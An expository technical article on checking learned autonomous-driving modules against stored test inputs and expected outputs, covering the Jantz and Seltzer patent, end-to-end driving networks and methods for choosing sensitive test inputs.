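# Checking a Learned Driving Module Against Stored Expected Outputs, at Startup and While Driving

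## What the check is and why a digital signature is not enough

A behaviour-integrity check is a test that an autonomous vehicle runs on one of its own learned components. The vehicle feeds the component a test input and compares the result with the correct output, which the component's makers have stored. If the two agree within a set limit, the component passes. The vehicle can run the check at startup, before it moves, and at intervals while it drives. The aim is to find out whether a component that engineers approved before release still behaves the same way in a particular car, perhaps years later.

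The name comes from Jantz and Seltzer's *Methods and systems for validating an autonomous system* (2018), a patent filed in 2015 and held by Nagravision, a Swiss security-technology company. The inventors paired the new check with an older one, the digital signature, and reserved the new one for components that keep learning after the sale. Chip makers, vehicle developers and hardware-test researchers have described related designs. Much of this material consists of patents, which describe proposals and are not evidence that any car on the road carries the equipment.

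### What a learned driving module takes in and puts out

A learned driving module is a vehicle component whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. According to the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), AI models in automated vehicles locate the vehicle, interpret its surroundings, plan a path, control the vehicle and manage interaction with the user.

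An object detector, for example, takes in a camera image as a grid of brightness and colour values and outputs a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's class, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", the coordinates of a box around it, and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. A trajectory planner, which runs later in the process, takes in the positions and speeds of objects, along with the intended route, and outputs a series of points that the car should pass through in the next few seconds.

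Jantz and Seltzer sketch a chain of such modules. A neural network groups three-dimensional sensor data into clusters, one per object. A classifier names each cluster, and a threat-assessment module rates how dangerous each named object is. Finally, a conventional program called the "behavior arbiter" turns ratings and movements into driving commands. Each learned stage has a defined input and output, so a tester can feed a known input to any of them and read the result immediately after that stage.

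Newer systems have fewer such places. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* contrasts the traditional arrangement of separate components with "end-to-end" driving, in which one model takes in sensor data and produces the vehicle's trajectory. A tester can still give such a model a known input, but the stored answer is a path through traffic, and several paths may be equally acceptable.

Whatever its task, a neural network consists of a very large number of simple units. A single unit computes

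y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x values are its inputs, the w values are weights, b is an offset called the bias, and g is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, step by step, until the outputs come close to the answers in the training examples. The program that carries out the multiplications and additions can be the same for a detector of stop signs and a detector of tumours. What distinguishes one from another is the layout of the units and a file of parameters, often many millions of them.

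Anyone who changes those numbers therefore changes how the car drives, without changing any ordinary code. Jantz and Seltzer give the example of a hacker who modifies the weights of a vehicle's perception network. Real hazards disappear from the car's map of its surroundings, and a phantom object appears directly ahead. The car swerves to avoid it and may hit a person on the pavement.

### The code-integrity check and its limits

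The usual defence against such changes is a code-integrity check, which tests whether the stored software or parameters match what the manufacturer approved, bit for bit. Before release, the manufacturer runs the parameter file through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file yields a completely different hash, and hash functions are designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. The manufacturer then signs the hash with a private key that never leaves its premises, and ships the file and the signature together.

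A protected program in the vehicle recomputes the hash from the current file. It then uses the manufacturer's public key, stored in memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite, to check whether the signature matches the new hash. If it matches, the file is the one the manufacturer signed. Otherwise, something has changed, and the vehicle does not load the file.

Safety engineers used a simpler version of this comparison long before cars had neural networks. IEC (2000), in part 7 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, describes condensing a block of memory into a remainder of 8 or 16 bits, storing it, and recomputing it in later tests. The 8-bit version detects about 99.6 per cent of possible bit failures and the 16-bit version about 99.998 per cent, because a random corruption has roughly one chance in 2⁸ = 256, or in 2¹⁶ = 65,536, of producing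 the same remainder. IEC calls this remainder a "signature" too, but it is computed without a secret key, so an intruder who can rewrite the memory can also rewrite the remainder. The method therefore offers little protection against attack, although it does protect against accidental corruption.

A digital signature is too exact for a module that is supposed to change. A changeable module is a learned module whose parameters can change after the car is sold, by download or by learning on the vehicle (Jantz and Seltzer say "dynamic-code module"). A download can include a new signature, but parameters learned on the vehicle have none because the manufacturer has never seen them. A single training step, even a beneficial one, may alter thousands of parameters, and the hash then no longer matches. Jantz and Seltzer give this as their reason for leaving such modules out of the signature check.

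If the vehicle signed its own parameters after every learning step, it would need a private key on board, where an intruder might get at it. A valid signature would also prove only that the learning program had written the file, not that the car drives well with the new parameters.

Even if a module never changes, a hash covers only its stored numbers, not the arithmetic that combines them with a camera image to produce a detection. Suppose a multiplier in the chip has a stuck-at fault, a permanent defect in which one circuit line always reads 0 or always reads 1. Every product that depends on that line may be wrong, even though the parameter file is intact and its signature is valid. The hash calculation is unlikely to expose the defect because it often runs on a different processor from the one that runs the network.

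### Testing with known answers

A behaviour-integrity check runs the module and compares its output with a stored expected output, so it tests the module's stored numbers and its arithmetic together. In an invented example, the vehicle's memory holds a picture of a street with a stop sign and the expected output for it, which is the class "stop sign" and a box with its left, top, right and bottom edges at pixels 412, 118, 468 and 174. The tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a pass, is 4 pixels for each edge. At startup the car runs the picture through its detector and gets "stop sign" at 413, 117, 469 and 174. The detector passes because the class matches and no edge is off by more than 1 pixel. It would have failed if it had returned "speed limit", a box 30 pixels too far left, or nothing. In general, a module passes if every class matches and |aᵢ − eᵢ| ≤ tᵢ for each number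 i in the output, where aᵢ is the actual value, eᵢ the expected value and tᵢ the tolerance.

The picture in this example is a test input, which patents usually call a "test vector". Jantz and Seltzer also apply the idea to the car's response. After a test inserts a stop sign into the sensor data, the acceptable outputs may include braking at a preset threshold.

Cryptographers have long tested their own equipment this way. In a known-answer test, a device encrypts a fixed message with a fixed key and compares the result with a stored one. Such tests are part of FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules. Android's programmers generated nearly all the stored answers in its self-test code by running other implementations that they already knew to be good. The code tests both encryption and decryption for each cipher, but only one key size per algorithm, so it covers only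 a sample of the possible cases.

FIPS 140-3 also moved most algorithm self-tests from power-up to just before an algorithm's first use, according to atsec (2024), a firm that evaluates such modules. One exception is the algorithm that a module uses to check the integrity of its own software, which still needs its self-test at power-up. The module's code-integrity check therefore depends on a small behaviour check, because a hash comparison is useless if the circuit or program that computes the hash is broken.

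The check also derives from the "test pattern" used in functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must not fail dangerously. IEC describes it as a cyclical test of input and output units, independent of the data that normally flows through them, which compares observations with the expected values for a defined pattern. It is meant to detect stuck-at faults and cross-talk, the leakage of a signal from one line to another. IEC sets two conditions that also apply to vehicles. The pattern, its reception and its evaluation must be independent of one another, so that one defect cannot both cause an error and hide it. The test must also not unduly influence the equipment under control. For example, a stop sign in the stored test data must not make the car brake in traffic.

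Lecture slides from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, divide hardware testing into four steps: generating a pattern, applying it, observing the response and comparing the result. In the slides, the comparison can come out as "okay", "not okay" or "inconclusive". Engineers design the patterns to target particular faults, and judge a test by its fault coverage, the share of a stated list of faults that it detects. Coverage can be low even for simple circuits. IEC credits one software self-test of a processor's registers and instruction decoder with only 90 per cent. The hardware part of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that grew out of IEC 61508, has an annex on evaluating diagnostic coverage, according to the contents list of ISO (2011).

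A cipher or a working data line has exactly one right output for each input. A learned module usually has a range of acceptable outputs, and it can give the right answer on one image and fail on a nearly identical one. Passing a check on a few stored inputs is therefore much weaker evidence that a learned module will work on all other inputs than it is for a cipher.

Whether a module is good enough to drive is a question for development. *Verification of the learned model*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, describes a stage at which testers give a trained model many test cases and compare its outputs with predefined expected results, to gather evidence about how it handles inputs absent from the training data. The check in the vehicle makes the same comparison with far fewer test cases. It can show that an approved module has changed, but it does not detect weaknesses the module already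 had when it was approved.

### Four causes of wrong behaviour

A module that once behaved acceptably can go wrong because of a hardware fault, tampering, a faulty update, or drift (gradual change from many small updates as the module learns on the vehicle). A digital signature check and a comparison with stored expected outputs can detect different problems.

| Cause | Code-integrity check | Behaviour-integrity check |
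|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault in the memory holding the parameters | Detects it, if the check reads the damaged copy | Detects it only if the damage changes a test output enough |
| Hardware fault in the arithmetic circuits | Does not detect it | Detects it if a test input exercises the faulty circuit and the error shows |
| Tampering with parameters after signing | Detects it in a fixed module; gives no usable result in one that learns on the vehicle | Detects it if a test output leaves its tolerance |
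| Faulty update, properly signed | Does not detect it | Detects it if the error affects a test input |
| Drift from learning on the vehicle | Fails at the first change, good or bad | Detects it once a test output leaves its tolerance |

Each check can catch hardware faults that the other misses. A hash detects a single damaged memory cell even if the value stored there barely affects the driving, and running the module on a stored image tests circuits that the hash doesn't use. Both can miss a transient fault, such as a bit that flips and then recovers, if it occurs between runs.

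A digital signature detects tampering with a fixed module more reliably than stored images do. Changing any bit makes the signature check fail, whereas a stored image reveals only changes that affect the module's output for that image. An attacker who tampers with the module before the manufacturer signs it may escape both checks, especially by planting a hidden trigger, an input pattern that makes an otherwise normal module misbehave.

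For faulty updates, the stored-output check is more useful than a signature. A signature proves where a file came from and catches a damaged download, but the manufacturer also signs files that contain its own mistakes. The harder case is an intact file that works in the laboratory but misbehaves in the car. Promwad's *Why OTA Updates for ML Models in Cars Fail* describes model updates that pass offline validation and then behave differently across the fleet. The causes it gives include compiled files tied to one generation of accelerator chip, and update campaigns that confirm that a model has been installed but not that it has loaded. Promwad is an engineering vendor, so its account is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. Running a stored image in the car tests the compiled model on the chip that will use it.

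A learning system can drift without an attacker or a defect. In Jantz and Seltzer's example, a car's learning system picks up unsafe driving habits from its owner. A signature check fails after the first learning step whether the car has learned something good or bad, so the failure carries no information. A behaviour check can separate small changes from large ones. If each update shifts one edge of the stop-sign box by a thousandth of a pixel in the same direction, the detector will exceed the 4-pixel tolerance after about 4,000 updates. This works only if the comparison is always with the original answer, because a check against the previous day's output would pass every day.

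### Whether cars on the road learn on board

How much drift matters depends on whether production vehicles change their own driving networks. The sources from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that the networks stay fixed until a download replaces them. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, describes training a model on a data-centre supercomputer, testing and validating it in simulation, and only then installing it in the vehicle, where the onboard computer runs sensor data through it. Over-the-air updates can add capabilities throughout the car's life. NVIDIA's description does not include training aboard the car, but does not rule it out either. The International Transport Forum says that "self-learning AI tools" call for particular care over explainability, but does not present them as the norm.

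A car that only records scenes for the next round of training does not change the network it is running, so a signature on that network stays valid. Such data collection is easy to mistake for learning on board. Porsche's *The Big Loop*, a 2021 article, describes a test vehicle whose neural network recognises when another car is about to cut in and is continually trained further on scenes from test drives. This was a development project alongside the regular production system.

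Regulators have been wary of anything beyond that. Before its May 2021 session, the UN's working party on automated vehicles considered continuous learning in an individual car, as opposed to a whole fleet, an unresolved issue, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Two years later, according to the site, the French expert welcomed the principle that software should be "validated and then frozen", and the expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. A 2023 draft UN resolution, also summarised on the site, recommended that updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. None of these opinions and recommendations is a binding ban.

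The UN's work on AI in vehicles has not yet settled the question of change after sale. A risk catalogue from April 2026, available on GlobalAutoRegs, notes that current rules may need evaluation to cover the testing and updating of AI. Another draft from the same year, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists "concept drift" among the operational risks. This term usually means that the world changes while the network stays the same, for instance because new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, which is different from drift as defined above. A check with stored images cannot reveal concept drift because the images stay the same too.

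One supplier's description and a set of regulatory discussions suggest that on-board learning is the exception for driving functions, though they cannot rule out that some production cars adapt learned parameters by themselves. Jantz and Seltzer gave as the reason for their check that a learning module cannot keep a valid signature, which therefore applies to few of today's cars, if any. For a car with a fixed network, the stronger reasons for the check are faulty circuits and updates that malfunction on the car's hardware.

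## A complete design, from secure startup to the decision to drive

Jantz and Seltzer's patent, US 10,073,965, describes the whole procedure, from the moment a car's computer switches on to the decision whether the car may drive itself. Nagravision filed it in December 2015, and the US patent office granted it in September 2018. The patent gives enough detail to follow the design step by step and find its gaps. It reports no experiment, so it doesn't give run times, the number of test inputs or an estimate of how many faults or intrusions the check would catch.

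### From switching on to permission to drive

The procedure starts with secure boot, which Jantz and Seltzer mention but don't explain. Usually, a small program in read-only memory checks the digital signature of the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the next in the same way. Here, secure boot is meant to start a trustworthy secure monitor, the protected program or processor that runs both integrity checks and determines whether the car passes.

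The secure monitor first checks the signature on the car's fixed code, which includes the "behavior arbiter". The arbiter combines sensor data with the navigation system's route and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. Jantz and Seltzer illustrate its logic with a rule that makes the car brake to a halt for any pedestrian ahead. An intruder who found that rule could invert it, so that the car speeds up instead and no longer responds to the brake pedal. A signature check would catch the edit, and it suits the arbiter because the arbiter has no reason to change between official updates. If the check fails, the car locks down or allows only manual driving.

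If the fixed code is intact, the monitor checks the changeable module next. It takes a test input from memory, verifies its signature and decrypts it, then does the same for the expected output. The signature prevents an intruder from swapping a hard test for an easy one, and the encryption hides the test's contents.

The monitor then feeds the test input to the module. In the patent's startup diagram, the neural networks receive both live sensor data and the stored reference data, so the test runs on the networks that will drive the car. Testing a separate copy would prove much less, because an intruder could alter the working networks without changing the copy.

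The monitor compares the module's output with the stored range of acceptable outputs. In their patent, Jantz and Seltzer list families of hash functions, such as MD and SHA, among the example algorithms for this comparison. But a hash function cannot show whether a number lies within a range, because its results for 412 and 413 are as unrelated as its results for 412 and 9,000. It could confirm only that two outputs are identical or that the stored data are intact.

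The last step combines the results. Claim 1 of the patent requires both checks to pass. With n test inputs, the rule is

permit autonomous driving = C and B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ,

where C is true if the fixed code is unmodified and Bₖ is true if the module's output for test input k lies within its range. A car with an intact arbiter and a detector that misses the stop sign in a test may not drive itself, and neither may a car with a perfect detector and an altered arbiter. After a pass, normal startup continues, and only then does the arbiter begin to command the steering and brakes. After a failure, the car may fall back to manual driving, shut down completely or reset the learned module. Jantz and Seltzer would also let the monitor repeat the checks on the road by adding test data to live sensor data.

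### What Nagravision claimed and what it only described

In a patent, the numbered claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. The description explains the invention and often covers much more than the claims do. An independent claim, such as claim 1, stands by itself, while a dependent claim adds a feature to it.

| Part of the design | Status in the granted patent |
|---|---|
| Both checks must pass, or autonomous driving stops | Required by claim 1 (a method) and claim 15 (a processor) |
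| The system verifies the test input's signature, then decrypts it | Required by claims 1 and 15 |
| Manual driving, complete shutdown or reset after a failure | Added by dependent claims 4 to 6 |
| Random choice and modification of test inputs | Added by dependent claims 7 to 10 |
| The arbiter as the fixed module | Added by dependent claim 11 |
| Neural network, classifier or threat assessment as the module under test | Added by dependent claims 12 to 14 |
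| Secure boot, the simulated car, data rates, and whether checks run at startup or on the road | Described only |

Claim 1 was narrowed before the patent was granted. In their application, published in June 2017, Jantz and Seltzer claimed any method that combined a code-integrity check on a fixed module with a behaviour-integrity check on a changeable one. The granted claim adds the signed and encrypted test input, the stored range of outputs and the rule that both checks must pass. A carmaker that ran both checks but only logged failures would fit the 2017 wording but not the granted wording, under which a failure disables autonomous operation.

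Claim 1 requires only that the expected outputs be stored, whereas in the description they are also signed and encrypted, like the test inputs. If they were stored unprotected, an intruder could widen the acceptable range until a damaged module passed. Claim 1 also does not mention learning or define "dynamic-code module", so it is unclear from the wording alone whether a network that changes only by download counts as one.

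Claim 14, on threat assessment, seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it calls for comparing a list of classified objects with a stored threat matrix, which is a different kind of data. The description more sensibly compares the module's threat matrix with the stored one.

### Where test data enter and where results come out

Each of the three dependent claims on learned modules covers one stage of the driving chain. In claim 12, the monitor sends 3D sensor data to the neural network and reads the clustered objects it produces. In claim 13, the monitor gives clusters to the classifier and reads the classified objects. In claim 14, it gives classified objects to the threat-assessment module, which outputs the threat matrix, a rating of the danger from each object. The description adds a test of the whole chain, in which raw sensor data enter at the start and the monitor judges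 how a simulated car would drive.

The amount of data to handle differs greatly between these choices because each stage discards most of what it receives. Jantz and Seltzer give approximate rates of 10 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for the live 3D data, 1 GB/s after the neural network, 100 megabytes per second (MB/s) after the classifier, and 10 MB/s for movement vectors and threat levels. The rate is about 100 kilobytes per second (KB/s) for the arbiter and 10 KB/s, a millionth of the initial rate, for the actuators, which move the steering and brakes.

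The storage sizes below are for a five-second test sequence. They follow from the patent's rates, without compression, and include both the test input and the expected output.

| Test data enter | Result read | Stored data | Stages left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Clustered objects | 55 GB | Classifier, threat assessment, arbiter |
| Classifier | Classified objects | 5.5 GB | Neural network, threat assessment, arbiter |
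| Threat assessment | Threat matrix | 550 MB | Neural network, classifier, arbiter |
| Neural network | Simulated car's behaviour | About 50 GB | No learned stage, but acceptable driving can hide an error in one |

Testing only the threat assessment takes a hundredth of the storage needed to test the neural network, but it doesn't check the network that has to find the pedestrian. In Jantz and Seltzer's example of an attack, the hacker changes the weights of the perception network. A test that gives the threat-assessment module a correct list of objects would miss this change.

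Checking only the final output of the chain saves little storage, because the sensor data take up nearly all the space. Engineers could instead test all three learned stages separately with one recording, using each stage's expected output as the test input for the next. This takes about 55.6 GB, roughly a tenth more than the 50 GB needed for the whole-chain test, and it shows which stage has failed.

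One weakness of separate tests is that each stage receives a perfect input, whereas on the road it receives the previous stage's output, including any small errors. A classifier might pass with ideal clusters but fail with the slightly ragged ones that an updated neural network produces. Separate tests can also miss faults in the connection between stages, such as when one module starts reporting distances in centimetres and the next still reads them as metres. A whole-chain test covers these connections, but it can miss an error in one stage that doesn't affect the driving. If the detector overlooks a parked car well clear of the route, the simulated car follows the same path as before, and the test passes.

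Preparing the data takes time too. If a secure monitor could verify and decrypt 1 GB per second, an assumed figure, it would need 50 seconds to prepare the five-second sensor recording, which few drivers would accept at every startup. A single frame, about 333 MB at 30 frames per second, is more practical and is enough to test a module that treats every frame separately. The "movement extractor" in the patent's chain uses earlier 3D data to work out how objects are moving, so testing it takes a sequence of frames. The monitor must first clear the module's memory of recent traffic, which would otherwise affect the result.

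The behaviour check covers only the part of the chain between the sensors and the actuators, so none of the four options tests the sensors. Jantz and Seltzer describe an attack in which rogue software on the microcontroller of a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, discards any data that looks "pedestrian sized". A test input that enters after the lidar never passes through that software, so the network detects the pedestrian in the test but receives no data about the one on the road. Similarly, malicious code in a brake controller could ignore a correct command. For these components, the patent relies on signature checks, secure boot and encrypted communication.

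### Checking the module through a simulated car

A simulated car lets the monitor check driving behaviour instead of lists of objects. The learned modules analyse the test data and pass their results to a "car simulator", a program that calculates how a car would respond. The simulator reads its "ideal car characteristics" from an encrypted file. The monitor checks whether the simulated car brakes appropriately for the weather, avoids collisions and stops at stop signs. For a child running into the road, for instance, the acceptable outputs are ranges of braking and steering.

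This approach tolerates harmless changes. After an update, a detector may draw its boxes a few pixels larger and rate a distant cyclist as slightly more dangerous, yet the car may stop at the same place. Comparing boxes could then raise a false alarm by failing a module that is fit to drive, while comparing stopping distances would not. A limit in metres from a stop line is also easier to justify than a limit on the numbers in a threat matrix, because it relates directly to traffic law.

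The patent describes sending the analysed sensor data to the simulator but does not state whether the real arbiter chooses the simulated car's commands. If the simulator contains its own copy of the arbiter, the test misses any fault in the way the real one receives its data. The simulated car also has ideal characteristics, with no worn tyres or weak brakes, so the simulation tests the decision to brake but not whether the real car can stop in time.

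A stored recording also stops matching the simulation once the simulated car reacts. If the car brakes, its cameras should show the scene from further back, but the recording continues as if the car had kept its speed. A test is called open-loop if the car's actions don't affect what it sees next, and closed-loop if they do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, in which the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Waymo considers such replays insufficient and relies on large-scale closed-loop simulation to evaluate its driving system. Jantz and Seltzer do not describe a way to generate new sensor data in response to the simulated car's actions. With stored data alone, the monitor can check the first second or two of the car's response, before the recording differs too much from the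 simulation.

An experiment at Bosch shows how much a short open-loop test can miss. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took a camera-based planner and replaced its images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The modified planner had the road layout and the car's own speed and acceleration, but no information about current traffic. They tested it on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark. In the first version they tried, the planner is given one moment of a real drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The planner without cameras scored 91.1, and the original scored 93.7. A planner that only held its speed scored 20.7, so the benchmark was not trivially easy.

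The car's initial motion is part of the explanation. In most of the scenes the researchers examined where the modified planner stopped at a crosswalk or red light, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking. The modified planner also drove more cautiously than the original, and cautious driving avoids many collisions within four seconds.

RealEngine is a simulator that can run the same kind of scene in open-loop and closed-loop tests. In open-loop tests, the two planners scored almost the same, 87.1 without cameras and 86.6 with them. In closed-loop tests, the planner without cameras scored 72.3 and the original scored 88.2. When the simulator inserted additional road users, those scores fell to 28.1 and 53.8. RealEngine has only 14 ordinary scenes and 21 safety tests, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the planner without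 cameras also did worse on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes, where it scored 34.7 and the original scored 61.0.

The Bosch team retrained its planner to work from memory, so the result does not show that a car with a broken camera network would drive this well. It does show that, in a simulated-car check, a few seconds of acceptable driving is weak evidence that the module has detected the traffic. The evidence is stronger if the test begins before the car has reacted and includes a hazard that the car cannot handle by continuing as before or by driving cautiously.

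### When one network does the whole job

The entry and reading points in claims 12 to 14 exist because the patent's chain consists of separate modules. Tesla has abandoned that arrangement. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), that a single network takes in camera pixels and other sensor data and produces the car's next action, without an explicit step for perceiving vehicles or road boundaries. Such a network has no separate interfaces for clusters, classified objects or a threat matrix. Test data must therefore enter with the raw sensor input, and the only output the network must produce is the action.

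This requires the most expensive kind of test input. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), a translation of a post by Elluswamy, gives illustrative figures of seven cameras, 36 frames per second, 5 million pixels per frame and 30 seconds of history. Multiplying them gives

7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 = 37.8 billion pixels.

At one byte per pixel, one test input with a full history would take up about 38 GB before compression. The network divides the images into about 1.5 billion patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and the map, motion and audio data bring the total to roughly 2 billion input units. The network computes two numbers from these units, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

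Two numbers are easy to store and compare, but they contain little information about what the network has recognised. A car might slow down gently because the network has detected a pedestrian or a red light, or because it is responding to something irrelevant. A path contains somewhat more information than direct commands, but it can still look right when perception has failed.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Nanjing University and NVIDIA, describes an experiment on VAD, a research planner trained end to end. When the researchers replaced all its camera images with blank ones, object detection failed completely, yet the planned paths were hardly any worse by the usual measures. When they changed the speed given to the planner as the car's own, the paths changed drastically. Nearly three quarters of the driving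 in the dataset they used, nuScenes, was straight ahead, so the car's current motion was often enough to predict where it would go next. VAD is an old research model, and a current production network may depend much more on its cameras. But blank images resemble a severe perception fault, and a test that checked only the path would probably have missed it in many of these scenes.

Averages can hide such problems even when individual paths do change. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited another research planner, SparseDrive, by removing detected objects one at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. In some frames, an object that could not physically affect the car shifted the path as much as one the car had to avoid. Yet suppressing all such irrelevant objects changed the planner's standard error scores, which are averages over many scenes, by less than 0.1 metres.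 A behaviour check should therefore compare each path with the expected output for that test input, because an average over the whole set could stay within tolerance while the network's response to one important scene changed completely.

An end-to-end network can have additional outputs for a tester to read. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy described outputs for vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which engineers use to find out why the network chose a wrong action. In Li and colleagues' experiment, such outputs would have revealed the failure that wasn't visible in the path. But they don't prove that the network uses what it detects. *MAP* (2025), a paper on a planner that draws on its own predicted map, describes the accuracy of such intermediate results, and whether the planner uses them at all, as often overlooked. A network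 could report a pedestrian's position correctly and still plan a path through that position. A check on an end-to-end network therefore needs to compare both the additional outputs and the action with their stored expected values.

According to Elluswamy, Tesla also runs a copy of the network on each of the car's two chips and compares the copies while the car drives. This needs no stored answers and can expose a hardware fault in one chip. But if a faulty update reaches both chips, both copies can produce the same wrong action without the comparison detecting it.

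Waymo has kept more of the internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange "embeddings", long lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, and Waymo uses these readable outputs to validate the system while it drives. "End-to-end" here refers to the training, which adjusts every component in response to errors in the final decision. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that a model trained this way can still have separate modules, and that Waymo's engineers can still test each one independently.

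Much of the old test method would work on this type of model. The monitor could feed in sensor data and compare the resulting list of objects with the expected one, as in claim 12. The embeddings are harder to check. A tester can store them and measure any change, but nobody can easily tell how large a change must be to matter for driving. Retraining may also change what all the numbers in them mean, so each update would need a new set of expected outputs.

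Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer needs no stored answers because it evaluates the current path in the current traffic. According to Waymo, however, the layer is itself partly learned, so it can also develop faults. A behaviour-integrity check would suit it well. The test input could be a short description of a scene and a path that runs through a pedestrian, with rejection as the expected output. The check would also need some safe paths, because otherwise a faulty layer that rejected everything would pass.

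## Choosing the test inputs

A secure monitor has time and memory for only a few test inputs, whereas a driving network may have many millions of parameters and run on thousands of arithmetic circuits. The choice of inputs therefore determines which errors the check can reveal. Jantz and Seltzer's claims include choosing test inputs at random and modifying them, but if the inputs in the collection reveal few errors, a random choice from them will too. Most of the work on finding better inputs has come from hardware-test engineers looking for broken circuits and security researchers looking for tampering with models that run on someone else's cloud servers.

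### Selecting, altering and generating images

*AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) sorts thirteen published methods by how they obtain their test images. Selection keeps the most useful existing images, mutation alters existing images, and generation creates new ones. Two of the methods combine selection with generation.

Selection suits a car because an engineer can state and defend the correct answer for a recorded street scene. The difficulty is finding the few recordings for which a damaged network gives a different output. In one method from the survey, Meng, Hosseini and Yang made many damaged copies of an image classifier by flipping bits in its weights or adding noise to them. They ran each candidate image through the copies and counted how often the predicted class changed. They then ranked the images by the sum of their scores for the different kinds of damage minus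 the spread between those scores, which favours images that are sensitive to every kind. With 20 images chosen this way, they missed very few damaged networks, even at a fault rate of 0.01 per cent.

An altered image can reveal errors in a network's weights better than any recorded image. A search program adjusts thousands of pixels slightly, so the change may be too small to see. Chen and Chakrabarty, also in the survey, altered the network as well. They watermarked their images and trained the network on them until its answers became extremely sensitive to weight errors. Doing this to a driving module would mean retraining an approved network and planting something very like a hidden trigger in it, which a carmaker would find hard to justify to a regulator.

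Generated images don't have to show a recognizable scene. The search that produces them can use any pixel values, including ones no camera would record, and can target a particular circuit. But such an image has no correct answer in terms of traffic, so the expected output is whatever the approved network produced on a fault-free processor. A failed test therefore shows that something has changed, but not whether the car would fail to detect a pedestrian.

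Porsia and colleagues also distinguish "behavioral" tests, which check the network, from "functional" tests, which check the processor. The earliest test images they found in the literature came from the DeepTest project of 2018 and were meant to expose a driving network's own mistakes. A functional test uses the network only to deliver chosen numbers to the hardware. A behaviour-integrity check can include both types of test.

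Testing the parameters and testing the processor require different inputs. If a weight changes from 0.50 to 0.45, the change affects every multiplication that uses the weight, whichever circuit carries it out. A good input for testing the parameters therefore produces an output that depends strongly on many weights. A stuck-at fault in one multiplier affects only that multiplier's calculations in which the stuck line should have had the other value. To test the processor, engineers need pairs of numbers that set each line in every multiplier to 0 and to 1, and that give a visibly different result if the line does not respond.

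### Why inputs near a decision boundary reveal small changes

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two or more classes tie for the highest score. A small change in the weights moves the boundary slightly, so the inputs most likely to change class are those closest to it.

In an invented example, the last stage of a sign classifier has two inputs and computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

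It outputs "stop sign" if z is positive and "speed limit" if z is negative. Its confidence in "stop sign" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The approved values are w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = 1 and b = −1. A fault reduces w₁ to 1.45.

| Test input (x₁, x₂) | z before | z after | Confidence in "stop sign" | Reported class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign (2, 2) | 4.000 | 3.900 | 98.2% → 98.0% | Stop sign, unchanged |
| Just inside the boundary (0.5, 0.26) | 0.010 | −0.015 | 50.2% → 49.6% | Stop sign → speed limit |
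| Just outside the boundary (0.5, 0.24) | −0.010 | −0.035 | 49.8% → 49.1% | Speed limit, unchanged |

A monitor that reads only the class misses the fault on the clear sign but detects it on one of the boundary inputs. The other boundary input would expose the opposite fault, since raising w₁ to 1.55 changes its z to 0.015. Inputs on both sides of the boundary therefore detect more faults than an input on one side. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) applies this idea by creating pairs of samples with the boundary between them.

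The advantage of boundary inputs depends on what the monitor reads. The raw score z changes by 0.1 for the clear sign and by only 0.025 for the boundary inputs, so in this example the clear sign would be more informative for a monitor that compared raw scores with a narrow tolerance. Boundary inputs are most useful when the monitor reads only the final class, or a confidence that levels off near 100 per cent.

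### From sensitive samples to boundary images

Research on such inputs began with a problem in cloud computing. A company that has uploaded a model can send it images and read the answers, but cannot inspect the parameters the cloud provider is actually using. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) searches for images that would get different answers if anyone altered the model.

Suppose that the network computes outputs f(W, x) from parameters W and an image x, and that an attacker adds an unknown change Δw to the parameters. For a small change,

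f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) Δw.

The tester cannot control Δw but can choose an image for which the derivative ∂f/∂W is large. He and colleagues therefore searched for

v = the x that maximises S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

where S(x) is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter under consideration. The search has two constraints: each pixel must stay between 0 and 255, and v must stay within a small distance ε of a natural image v₀. A program starts from v₀, calculates how S would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases S, resets any that have left the permitted range, and repeats.

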